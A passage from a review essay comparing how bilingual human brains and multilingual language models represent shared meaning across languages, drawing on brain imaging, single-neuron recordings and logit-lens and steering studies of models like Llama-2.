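| Occipital cortex (vision) | both sides | yes |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | – | left |
| Anterior insula | right | – |

The regions in both columns include areas for touch and vision, where few theorists would put a hub. Perhaps people picture a horse whichever language they hear the word in. The absence of the ATL from the reading study is only weak evidence against a hub there, since ordinary scans often miss activity in that region.

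In *Shared lexico-semantic representations in bilinguals*, Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026) asked when a bilingual's two languages converge. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 22 Spanish-English bilinguals who read nouns and then completed phrases aloud. From about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, a classifier could identify which language the person was using, even when the word was identical in both. In the same early period, a classifier trained on words in one language could identify their translations in the other. So the brain seems to keep track of the language and the meaning at the same time.

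They also trained a classifier to tell singular nouns from plural ones, and it worked across languages from about 50 milliseconds. They take this as a sign of a shared abstract code for number. That seems doubtful, because Spanish and English both form most plurals by adding an "s", and at 50 milliseconds the classifier could just be detecting the extra letter.

In *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with continuous text. Chen's dissertation, *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System* (2024), describes the experiment more fully. Six native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English read more than two hours of stories in each language, one word at a time, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers represented each word by 300 numbers, which are similar for a Chinese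 word and its English translation, and fitted a separate encoding model for each language. A model's weights for a voxel describe the voxel's tuning, meaning the kinds of words that make it more active.

Models fitted in English predicted brain activity in Chinese, and the other way round, throughout the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. The researchers sorted the well-predicted points on the cortex into five groups by the meanings they responded to: family, communication, thinking, places, and numbers and names. For 81% of these points, the group was the same in both languages. If the five groups were equally common and the two languages unrelated, about 20% would match by chance. The match was above 70% in each of the six people.

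Underneath this agreement there were small, systematic differences. Chen measured them by scaling each voxel's weights in English and Chinese, $\beta_{\text{en}}$ and $\beta_{\text{zh}}$, to length 1 and subtracting:

$$s = \frac{\beta_{\text{en}}}{\|\beta_{\text{en}}\|} - \frac{\beta_{\text{zh}}}{\|\beta_{\text{zh}}\|}, \qquad \|s\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\beta_{\text{en}}, \beta_{\text{zh}})$$

Two tunings with a cosine of 0.9 differ by a vector of length 0.45, so even very similar tunings can differ noticeably. Noise would also produce shifts, but in random directions, so Chen looked for a direction that recurred across voxels and people. The one Chen found ran from numbers and collections to actions and relationships. Voxels that responded to places, for example, were tuned more towards numbers in English and more towards actions in Chinese. One voxel in the parietal lobe responded to places in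 both languages but favoured words like "four" in English and "moving" in Chinese.

The participants read the same stories in both languages, which could inflate the agreement. If family members happened to appear in the tensest scenes, a response to tension would look like a response to family in both encoding models. Testing on a separate story reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chinese was also everyone's first language, so a shift between Chinese and English could equally be a shift between a first language and a second.

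### Single neurons

A voxel in Chen's scans has a volume of about 20 cubic millimetres and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, but electrodes in the brain can record individual neurons. An earlier study, *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task*, recorded single neurons using lists of Spanish and English words. Yan and colleagues used natural speech in *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (Cell, 2026). They recorded hundreds of neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe best known for its role in memory, in four patients whose epilepsy treatment required electrodes.

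All four patients had learned English and Spanish by about age five and used both daily. They listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language (Yan 2026, *The tower that never fell*). Two of them also read 99 short phrases aloud in both languages and held conversations with native speakers of each (Dolan 2026, *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*).

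According to Yan, a few in every hundred neurons fired at similar rates for a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". Most neurons were tuned quite differently in the two languages. A neuron might respond most strongly to one set of meanings in English and to a nearly unrelated set in Spanish.

The distances between words, however, were similar in the two languages. The researchers represented each word as a point in space, based on the firing of the whole population of neurons, and found that words close together in English had translations close together in Spanish. The two languages used almost the same neurons to almost the same degree. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the match in distances remained when the researchers left out the dictionary-like neurons. After rotating the English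 points to fit the Spanish ones, they could also predict the response to a Spanish word they had not used to find the rotation.

As in the earlier English and French example, this is shared geometry without shared coordinates. Under the 90-degree rotation in that example, the first unit's response to a French word was the negative of the second unit's response to its English translation. If the two units prefer unrelated things, each will seem to change its preferences completely when the language changes, even though every distance between words stays the same.

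Yan and colleagues' evidence has several weak points besides the small number of patients. English and Spanish have many words that sound alike. Dolan notes that one patient was under general anaesthesia and had already lost part of a temporal lobe. That patient's results largely resembled the others', which is odd if the geometry depends on understanding what one hears. Some of the geometry may reflect simpler properties, such as how common a word is. Noise also makes any single neuron's tuning look less consistent than it is, but it affects distances less because they pool hundreds of neurons. A neuron's match between languages should therefore be judged against how well its tuning matches between two halves of the recording in one language.

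### Why the ATL doesn't stand out

The studies are good evidence that people represent much the same meaning in much the same way whichever language they hear, but they are not evidence for a single hub. Neither Zada and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues single out the ATL. Zada and colleagues found the shared code across most of the regions that respond to stories, and Guo and colleagues found that it increased gradually across the cortex and peaked in areas for speech and language.

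Signal loss is a less convincing explanation here than usual, because the Little Prince scans took three readings per image, the first after 10 or 12.8 milliseconds, early enough to catch much of the signal that a later reading loses. Chen's scans took a single reading at 35 milliseconds, so they provide little evidence about the lower ATL either way. Even with a perfect signal, an encoding model would miss a hub whose voxels were equally active for every topic.

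The wide spread doesn't refute the hub-and-spoke theory, though. "Horse" and "paard" both arrive through the same sense, as speech, and differ only in how they sound. According to the theory, both words should lead to the same pattern in the hub, which should then call up the same knowledge in every spoke, including what a horse looks like, how it moves and what noise it makes. The theory therefore predicts a shared code in visual cortex. So do theories with several hubs, and so does Wernicke's old theory, which has no hub and in which either word would revive the same sensory memories. To separate these theories, researchers would need to show that the likeness between languages in other regions disappears when the ATL stops working. None of the studies of bilinguals or of groups of listeners tried this.

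Some of the similarity in brain responses across languages reflects sound rather than meaning. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, researchers recorded from the surface of the brain in eight Spanish-English bilinguals and found that responses to speech sounds were significantly correlated between the languages at 64 of 67 electrodes. Zada and colleagues obtained a similar result with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Hidden states that reflected the sound of the story predicted activity across languages in the early auditory cortex and some frontal and medial areas. English, Chinese and French share 19 speech sounds, and a long or excited sentence in one version of a story is likely to be long or excited in the others. These similarities in sound matter most for Guo and colleagues' map, because its peak lies in areas that process speech.

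### Geometry and coordinates, in brains and in models

Zada and colleagues compared separate English, Chinese and French versions of BERT, the model counterpart of comparing separate speakers. None of the models had been trained on the others' languages, so their hidden states had no common axes. The researchers used half of the sentences to find the best rotation from one model to another, then applied it to the other half. The correlation between the rotated hidden states and the real ones was higher than for untrained models, by 0.054 in the first layer and by up to 0.154 in the later middle layers. These differences are small, and they suggest that separately trained models of this kind share only part of their geometry. With multilingual BERT, the researchers compared sentences directly, without a rotation, and similarity rose up to the eighth of 12 layers, then fell.

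Separate brains seem to share some geometry without an exact match of parts, and so do separate models. Within a single multilingual model, the evidence favours coordinates shared across languages. Wu and colleagues found translations close together without any rotation, and Dumas and colleagues could average a concept over several languages and insert the result directly. In the bilingual hippocampus, however, the neurons' preferences changed with the language, and the researchers needed a rotation to map one language onto the other.

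This can be true even though 81% of the points on the cortex kept their group of meanings in Chen's result, because a scanner adds up the activity of the neurons in each voxel. In an invented example, a voxel contains three neurons, and their firing rates for Spanish are the English rates moved along by one neuron. That is a rotation in three dimensions, but it leaves the voxel's total unchanged.

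| Meaning | Three neurons, English | Three neurons, Spanish | Total, either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5, 2, 1 | 1, 5, 2 | 8 |
| cat | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 5, 3 | 9 |
| drum | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |

All the distances are the same in both languages. The first neuron responds more to animals in English and more to drums in Spanish. The total activity, which is roughly what a scanner records, is identical, so the voxel appears to respond more to animals in both. But the English pattern for "dog" has a cosine of 0.57 with the Spanish pattern for "dog" and 0.97 with the Spanish pattern for "drum". A brain like this would appear to share coordinates in Chen's experiment but would fail the test that Wu and colleagues gave to language models.

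Yan and colleagues ran the same analysis on multilingual BERT and report that it, too, has a shared geometry with distinct readout axes, meaning that the directions along which one reads a word's meaning differ between languages. This complicates the conclusion that brains rotate and models don't. Zada and colleagues compared sentences in this same model without a rotation.

The two results are compatible if the rotation is partial. If switching languages turned every vector by the same angle, a word and its translation would have a cosine of 0 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0.87 at 30 degrees. At 60 degrees, translations would still be much closer than unrelated words, whose cosine is typically near 0 once the part common to all words is removed. A model could therefore pass Wu and colleagues' test easily even if its axes for the two languages were clearly distinct. The directions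 for negation that Nguyen and colleagues found in larger models have cosines between 0.48 and 0.82, which correspond to angles of about 61 to 35 degrees.

The difference between neurons and models is therefore probably one of degree. Most hippocampal neurons had nearly unrelated tuning in the two languages, which suggests a large turn, whereas a large turn in a model would make most swaps of concepts between languages fail. Models may also have another way to keep languages apart. Dumas and colleagues describe a hidden state as the sum of a concept part and a language part. Adding a language part shifts all the words of a language by the same amount without changing the directions between them, so a concept from one language still works in another. The hippocampus may need stronger separation because it has to keep memories of similar events distinct. It is unknown whether the ATL is more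 like the hippocampus or a language model, because Yan and colleagues' electrodes were in the hippocampus and scanners can't measure the responses of individual neurons within a voxel.

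## Is the shared code tied to one dominant language, in models and in brains?

Wu and colleagues claim that a model's dominant language anchors its shared space, whereas the brain's hub is supposed to favour no language. The analogy between models and brains fails here only if models have such an anchor and people lack one, and neither is obvious.

### A detour through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found the pattern in Llama-2 before Wu and colleagues extended it to other models. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left its translation blank. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that the logit lens gives one probability for each. In the largest version, which has 80 layers,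 neither word stood out in the first 40. From there to about layer 70, "flower" was more probable, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary text. Their anchoring claim is a second inequality. Let $h$ be the hidden state after a piece of Chinese text, and let $e_{\text{en}}$ and $e_{\text{zh}}$ be the rows of the output matrix for the next word in English and in Chinese. An English-dominant model should then satisfy

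$$h \cdot e_{\text{en}} > h \cdot e_{\text{zh}}$$

The logit lens gives the English word the higher probability exactly when this holds. On 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, Llama-3's hidden states favoured the English word from about layer 17 to layer 31. In earlier layers, neither word did better than chance. Baichuan-2 was trained mostly on Chinese, and its middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, no language clearly led in the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a model can have a shared space that isn't tied to one dominant language, or at least not to one that the lens can detect.

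*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size trained on different amounts of Japanese. Llama-2 was trained on almost none. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The models had to translate 166 words, repeat them or guess them from a description. The table combines the main results with those of Wu and colleagues.

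| Model | Training text | Language processed | Nearest words in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Mostly English | Chinese, French or Japanese | English |
| Baichuan-2 | Mostly Chinese | English | Chinese |
| Swallow | Mostly English, then mostly Japanese | Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | French | English more than Japanese |
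| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Chinese | Japanese more than English |
| BLOOM | Fairly balanced | English or Chinese | Mostly symbols |

LLM-jp is the most informative case because it seems to have two dominant languages and to use whichever is closer to the output language. Swallow didn't follow this pattern when it translated between French and Chinese. English is therefore special only because most models were trained on more of it than of any other language.

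In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models freely write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared under the lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma 2, 69% from Mixtral, 55% from Llama 3.1 and 41% from Aya 23, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya small grammatical words such as "the" and "in" rarely did. If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, those words would presumably pass through English too.

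### What the lens cannot tell us

Schut and colleagues conclude that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. Wendler and colleagues, who are more cautious about their own finding, think that Llama-2 works with concepts that lean towards English and doesn't translate its input into English first. The logit lens can't easily separate these possibilities because its output is always a list of words, so even a perfectly neutral code would appear as some language.

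In an invented example, a hidden state has three components. The first measures how strongly the state represents a flower, the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds information that doesn't affect the choice of the next word.

| | Flower | English or Chinese | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| English word for flower | 3 | 1 | 0 |
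| Chinese word for flower | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The English word scores $2 \times 3 = 6$ and the Chinese word $2 \times 2 = 4$. If these were the only two words, the lens would give English a probability of

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{4}} \approx 0.88$$

The hidden state is exactly neutral between the two languages. The English word gets a higher probability because the model has learned a stronger link to it from the concept. The cosines are 0.30 for English and 0.28 for Chinese, and softmax makes this small difference look large.

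Wendler and colleagues have some evidence that real hidden states are like this. They measured how closely hidden states line up with the vocabulary as a whole, on a scale where a typical word scores 100%. In the largest Llama-2 model, the score stayed around 20% until layer 70, even though the lens already showed English as dominant, and then rose to about 30%. Most of what a hidden state contains in the middle layers therefore does not line up with the words of any language, and the lens cannot detect it.

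The amount of English detected depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states. The ordinary logit lens produced the most English. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, shifted the result towards the language of the task. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, so it could erase a real detour through English. For the third method, Bayazit and colleagues fitted a separate cluster to the hidden states of each language and checked which cluster a new hidden state fell into. This also gave less English than the ordinary lens. In Llama 3.1, for example, the cluster method already favoured the language of the prompt in layers where the ordinary lens still showed a strong English bias.

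The disagreement weakens the anchoring claim less than it seems to. A French cluster consists of hidden states that came from French text, so a new French sentence should land near it even if the whole cluster lies closest to English words. Cluster methods also have problems. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested a related measure on XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, which learned almost entirely from English. Both models scored 0.03 for sharing between languages, although on a measure based on nearest neighbours XGLM scored 0.44 and OPT 0.15. Bayazit and colleagues don't claim to know which method is right, since nobody has an independent record of a model's inner language to check the methods against.

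All this work agrees that the bias shrinks as training becomes more multilingual. Bayazit and colleagues found strong English alternatives in Llama-2, weaker ones in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. English is also not always the only language to appear. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model processed English clips, 38.5% of the words read from its middle layers were Chinese and 52.6% were English. The concept of a president appeared in English, Chinese and Korean. This is easier to explain if the model represents a concept that lies near words in several languages than if it represents meaning in English words.

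### English as a default

Better evidence comes from copying hidden states between runs. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's hidden state from the good run into the bad one. They mainly used a 34-layer version of Gemma 3. When the good run was translating into English, copying its state at layer 16 made the bad run switch to English too. A state from an unrelated sentence, or an average over many sentences, worked just as well as a state from the same sentence.

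Content could be transferred one layer later. On multiple-choice reading questions, copying a state from a successful run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question never gave much better accuracy than the 25% expected from guessing. A specific language other than English could be transferred only from about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1. This order partly revises the finding by Dumas and colleagues that Llama 2 settles the output language before the concept. In the newer models, the language seems to be settled first only when it is English.

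These models are biased towards English, and the bias affects their behavior. But the signal at layer 16 contains no information about the sentence. It is a default setting for the output language, which is different from a concept space built out of English.

Steering experiments test concepts more directly, but their results conflict. Schut and colleagues tried to steer models towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in a language other than English. Vectors derived from English worked better than vectors derived from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the space were universal, all languages would be about equally effective. But English vectors might just be less noisy, because the models know English best. Wu and colleagues also found English words only about as effective as words from the text's own language. *PRISM* (2026) steered how often models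 broke rules when they called external software tools. In Qwen, vectors from other languages typically worked as well as a language's own, but the English vector transferred worst.

### Three different claims

Saying that a model thinks in English, or that a person thinks in their first language, can mean any of three things.

- Mediation: the system passes through words of the dominant language on its way between another language and meaning.
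- Shaping: the system's concepts are arranged as they are partly because of the language it learned most from.
- Storage: the system holds its meanings in the terms of that language, so that without the language there would be no meanings.

Mediation through a dominant language is easy to see in the text that models write before they answer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most models reason mainly in English whatever the language of the question, although one large Qwen model reasoned entirely in the prompt's language on one test. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that models using software tools often translate a task into English first. When the researchers removed the translation tool, the models that relied on it most became less consistent across languages. Models told to reason in the task's own language complied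 less than 1% of the time.

It is much less certain that English acts as an intermediate step inside the hidden states. The lens shows that a hidden state is close to an English word, but not that the model's output depends on that word. A direct test would remove the part of a hidden state that distinguishes the English word from the Chinese one, and see whether the model can still produce the Chinese word. If it can, the English word was not a necessary step in producing the Chinese one.

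There is stronger evidence that the languages a model learns shape the shared code. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed only in the languages they learned. Some learned only English, and the rest learned English and one of eight other languages. The researchers aligned each pair of models by rotation, using 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" lies between red and white. In all 32 comparisons, a bilingual model differed more from an English-only model than two English-only models with different random starting points typically differed from each other. This held even when both models had read the same amount of English, and the difference was largest in the middle layers on average. The added languages had therefore changed how the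 concepts were arranged relative to one another, not just their coordinates.

But in that experiment the added language influenced English, so the result doesn't by itself show that a dominant language shapes the others. There is other evidence that it does. When Zhong and colleagues asked models questions whose answers depend on culture, such as the month in which the school year starts in Japan, the middle layers at first gave answers biased towards the culture of the latent language. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites findings that models overuse English-like vocabulary and sentence structure in other languages. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained models on English and one other language. The second language made the models worse at predicting English in all four pairs, while transfer from English was not consistently harmful.

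The idea that models store concepts in English has little support, since BLOOM and the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without any English both have a space shared across languages. English-dominant models could still be a special case. But even there, Dumas and colleagues got a more useful vector for a concept by averaging it over several languages, which would be odd if the model stored concepts in English and the other languages' versions were poor copies.

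### A first-language detour in people

The brain scans of English, Chinese and French listeners can't settle whether the brain's shared code is tied to a person's dominant language. Each group heard its own dominant language, so a code tied to that language and a neutral code would give the same results. Bilingual people are the right ones to test, and psychologists have argued about them for decades.

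In 1994 Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed a mediation account called the revised hierarchical model. *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* explains that in this model, a bilingual person has a separate store of words for each language, and both stores connect to a single set of concepts. At first, second-language words have only weak links to the concepts, so a Spanish speaker starting to learn English gets from "dog" to "perro", and from there to the meaning. With practice, the direct link gets stronger and the translation step becomes unnecessary.

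The detour in Llama-2 comes at a later stage than this one. In the human theory, a person reaches the first-language word before the meaning, while working out what a foreign word means. The English word in Llama-2 appears after half the layers and is a version of the word the model is about to produce.

In a masked priming experiment, a word appears too briefly for the person to notice it, followed by its translation, and researchers measure how much the hidden word speeds up the response. *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* explains that, under the revised hierarchical model, a first-language word should speed up the response to a second-language word more than the reverse, and that this gap should close as people become fluent. *Masked Translation Priming With Concreteness of Cross-Script Cognates in Visual Word Recognition* found an asymmetry in Chinese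 learners of English, but it might only mean that people are slow to read a briefly flashed word in their weaker language.

Marc Brysbaert and Wouter Duyck argued in 2010 that psychologists should consider abandoning the model. They saw little evidence for two separate stores of words, and thought that second-language words have stronger direct links to meaning than the model allows. They preferred a rival theory called BIA+, in which both languages are generally active together, according to *Second Language Interference during First Language Processing by Arabic–English Bilinguals*. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* reviews newer studies of brain activity during translation and finds evidence both for and against the model. In one study, advanced Japanese learners of English used two frontal regions more when translating into English than out of it, but showed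 no such difference in Broca's area, where we would also expect one under the model.

### Unconscious translation

In a 2007 study by Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu, Chinese-English bilinguals seemed to translate English words into Chinese, their first language, without knowing it. They read pairs of English words and judged whether the two were related in meaning. They didn't know that the Chinese translations of some pairs shared a character. The translations of "east" and "thing", for instance, both begin with the character read as "dong". The shared character didn't change people's judgements, but it did reduce the N400, an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that is smaller when something has prepared the brain for that word.

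Later work partly confirms this. *Electrophysiological dynamics of Chinese phonology during visual word recognition in Chinese-English bilinguals* found a similar effect for the consonants and vowels of the Chinese translations, but tone had an effect only when people read Chinese, so the silent translation may be incomplete. *Electrophysiological correlates of masked orthographic and phonological priming in Chinese–English bilinguals* reviews many studies that found that reading English unconsciously activates Chinese. But *Testing for Nonselective Bilingual Lexical Access Using L1 Attrited Bilinguals* didn't replicate the result in Spanish-English bilinguals, though the effect went in the expected direction. This may be because Spanish and English share an alphabet, whereas Chinese characters connect more directly to meaning.

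Even where the effect is solid, it doesn't show that people need the Chinese word to understand the English one. In *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets*, Yang, Zhang and Jiang (2021) had Chinese speakers read pairs of Chinese words, some of which would begin with the same sound if translated into English. Among advanced learners of English, this shared sound changed the N400 as well. Nobody needs English to understand their native Chinese, so the translation must have been a side effect of understanding. Chinese translations could likewise be a side effect when these speakers read English. The timing fits this explanation, since Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta could identify a word's meaning across Spanish and English between about 100 and 200 milliseconds, well before the N400.

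Brain scans have found even less evidence of the first language. In *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading*, a 2026 study, Chinese-English bilinguals decided whether strings of letters were English words. The researchers looked for traces of English and Chinese spelling and sound in eight regions of the left hemisphere. They found traces of English sounds in all eight, but only a weak trace of Chinese sounds in one, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of regions tested. However, people can often recognise a word without thinking about its meaning, so this task gave them little reason to translate.

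### Age and proficiency

If the first language anchors a person's concepts, its influence should be greatest in people who learned their second language late or speak it badly. *Neural Assimilation and Accommodation in Trilinguals* tested this in 2026 with a 7-tesla scanner, in trilingual speakers of Chinese, English and Japanese. The similarity between brain patterns for Chinese and for each of the other languages was not significantly related to when people had learned that language or how well they knew it. This null result is weak evidence because the data are noisy, but it contrasts with the models, in which the amount of training text has a clear effect.

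The single-neuron recordings of Yan and colleagues can't show whether the brain's shared code is tied to a dominant language because, as Dolan points out, the patients were balanced bilinguals, with no clearly dominant language. Chen's scans can't separate the effects of Chinese itself from the effects of its being a first language.

A first language could plausibly shape the concepts that late learners use in both languages. Children learn their first language while learning what dogs and kitchens are, whereas *Embodied Semantics* notes that late learners often pick up vocabulary in a classroom. By then the concepts are already in place, and the new words have to fit them. The fit may be imperfect. Chen cites findings that the same concept can feel more emotional, or be easier to remember, in one language than in the other. Some theorists therefore hold that translations share only part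 of their meaning. But none of this shows that the first language shaped the shared part. Children also learn from seeing and touching things, and a Chinese speaker and an English speaker may have similar concepts of a dog mainly because the dogs they encounter are similar.

### Reasoning without language

People and models can be compared most sharply on the claim about storage, because some people lose most of their language. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, usually a stroke on the left side. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia who could no longer use word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do calculations with brackets and subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters. In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with similar problems who could reason about causes and about other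 people's false beliefs.

These men should have failed if thought ran on sentences of the first language. Their condition is nearly the reverse of semantic dementia, in which patients speak in fluent, grammatical sentences while gradually losing the meanings. Together, the two conditions are good evidence that meaning in adults doesn't depend on a working first language.

The evidence has limits. The men had the most difficulty with grammar, and a person can lose grammar but keep many words. Arithmetic also has its own symbols. All of the men had spoken normally for decades before their strokes, so language could already have shaped their concepts. Aphasia is therefore strong evidence against the idea that concepts are stored in language, somewhat weaker evidence against the idea that people need words when they reason, and almost no evidence against the idea that language shapes concepts.

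In people, the evidence best supports a limited form of mediation, in which first-language words often become active and beginners may depend on them. Shaping is plausible but poorly tested. In models, there is good evidence for shaping, but mediation in the hidden states remains an open question. Neither system seems to store its meanings in the words of one language. The contrast between a model that works in English and a language-neutral brain is therefore much too simple, and it comes partly from the methods, since the logit lens has no equivalent for the brain.

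### A matched test

A fair comparison would apply the same method to models and brains. The obvious candidate is a decoder trained to recognise concepts in one language and tested in another. However, comparing transfer in the two directions doesn't reliably show whether the dominant language anchors the shared code. An anchor might be expected to make the decoder transfer better from the dominant language to the weaker one than in reverse, but this difference can appear without an anchor, and the opposite difference can appear with one.

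Take a decoder that has to tell "dog" from "piano". Let $d_i$ be the difference between the average responses to the two words in language $i$, and let $\sigma_j$ be the amount of noise in language $j$. A simple decoder with plenty of training data from language $i$ measures new responses along the direction of $d_i$. When it is tested on language $j$, the gap between dogs and pianos, relative to the noise, is

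$$s_{i \to j} = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\sigma_j} = \frac{\|d_j\|}{\sigma_j}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two differences. The angle is the same in both directions. Only the strength of the signal in the test language varies. Suppose the signal is twice the noise in the dominant language and equal to it in the weaker one, and the cosine is 0.8. Transfer from dominant to weaker then gives 0.8, or about 66% correct, while transfer from weaker to dominant gives 1.6, or about 79%. The weaker language would look like the anchor.

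Models may have something like a dominant language. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that one language influenced another more strongly when English was the language being tested, which suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on the language being tested. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) also found that how well a language works as a source of steering vectors differs from how well it responds to them.

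Researchers can correct for this by dividing each transfer score by the score of a decoder trained and tested within the target language. In the example, this gives 0.8 in both directions, so the asymmetry disappears. The correction fails if the within-language decoder doesn't work. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a probe for grammar did no better than guessing in four of 17 languages, even when trained on the same language. For Hindi, it was right 37.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

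A third language makes it possible to detect an anchor without any asymmetry. If two weaker languages each depart from the dominant language (the anchor) in their own way, they should resemble each other less than either resembles the dominant language. If all three depart equally from a neutral code, every pair should be about equally similar. In the table, each weaker language has a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor in the first case, and all three languages have a cosine of 0.9 with the neutral code in the second.

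| Pair of languages | With a dominant anchor | With a neutral code |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant and second | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Dominant and third | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second and third | 0.64 | 0.81 |

*PRISM* offers a first comparison of this kind in models. Its steering directions were most alike for Spanish and Portuguese, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.95, and least alike for English and Hindi, at 0.41 to 0.82. If the shared code were anchored in English, English should have been at the centre. This is weak evidence against an English anchor, though, because Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and the directions concerned rules for using tools rather than the meanings of words. A better test would use unrelated languages and ordinary concepts, and would compare an English-dominant model with a Chinese-dominant one to see whether the centre shifts with the dominant language.

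In some frontal and medial regions, the trilingual speakers' brain patterns for Chinese, their first language, were more similar to those for English than to those for Japanese. To test whether Chinese anchors the shared code, researchers would have to compare both similarities with the one between English and Japanese, after correcting for how reliable the recordings are in each language.

Testing for mediation requires measuring timing instead. If a person understands English words through Chinese, then as they read an English word, a decoder trained on the sounds of Chinese words should succeed before a decoder for meaning does. The gap should shrink as their English improves. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta's magnetic recordings are fast enough for this test, but the study would need to follow people who are still learning English.

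## What in a language model would count as a spoke, and what controls the hub?

In the brain theory, the spokes are senses and actions, such as sight, sound, speech and handling objects. Most of the evidence for a shared space in language models instead concerns languages, which a text model receives in the same form, as strings of tokens. Wu and colleagues treat languages, Python code, pictures and sounds as "data types" and expect one hub to serve them all. This grouping is convenient for designing tests, but joining two languages is a different problem from joining two senses.

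### Languages are not senses

A Spanish-English bilingual uses the same ears and mouth for "perro" and "dog", so in the theory's terms the two words share the speech spoke. The theory explains how the sound of either word gets connected to what a dog looks like, but not how a bilingual person keeps the languages apart or answers in the right one, which its proponents weren't trying to explain.

The senses also need a hub for a reason that barely applies to languages. One sense can mislead, as shape does with the pear and the light bulb, and the other senses correct it. French rarely corrects English in this way, because French texts describe pears much as English texts do. In the extreme case, a concept has the same list of features, $v$, in both languages. Joining the two lists gives $(v, v)$, and for any two concepts

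$$\cos\big((v,v),(w,w)\big) = \frac{2\,v \cdot w}{\sqrt{2}\,\|v\|\,\sqrt{2}\,\|w\|} = \cos(v,w)$$

The second language duplicates the first, so it leaves every similarity unchanged. Real languages aren't perfect duplicates, and a model may learn facts from French text that its English text lacks. But joining languages mostly means aligning two copies of much the same structure, which a rotation can do even after the two have formed separately. No rotation of the shape features could separate the pear from the light bulb, because their shape features are identical.

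The translation results therefore show that models can align similar structures. The tests with pictures and sounds come closer to what the brain's hub is supposed to do.

### Candidates for a spoke

MIT's news article compared a model's early layers to spokes. They are a poor fit, because text in every language goes through the same early layers and the same weights, so these layers specialise in a stage of processing rather than in a kind of input. The last layers have the same problem, although the output language does become dominant there. Visual cortex responds when a person sees a goat, and in the theory it also helps to recall the goat's appearance when the person hears the word. But a model uses different layers to take in French and to produce it, so a French spoke would have to be split in two, with the hub in between.

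Language-specific features are a better candidate for a spoke. Harrasse and colleagues found more of them near the first and last layers of their larger models than in the middle, and damaging the French ones might impair French while sparing Chinese. But those features presumably deal with French spelling, word forms and grammar. The visual spoke holds the look of a goat's horns, which is part of knowing what a goat is. The French word for a goat isn't part of that knowledge in the same sense, so language-specific features are more like subdivisions of the speech spoke.

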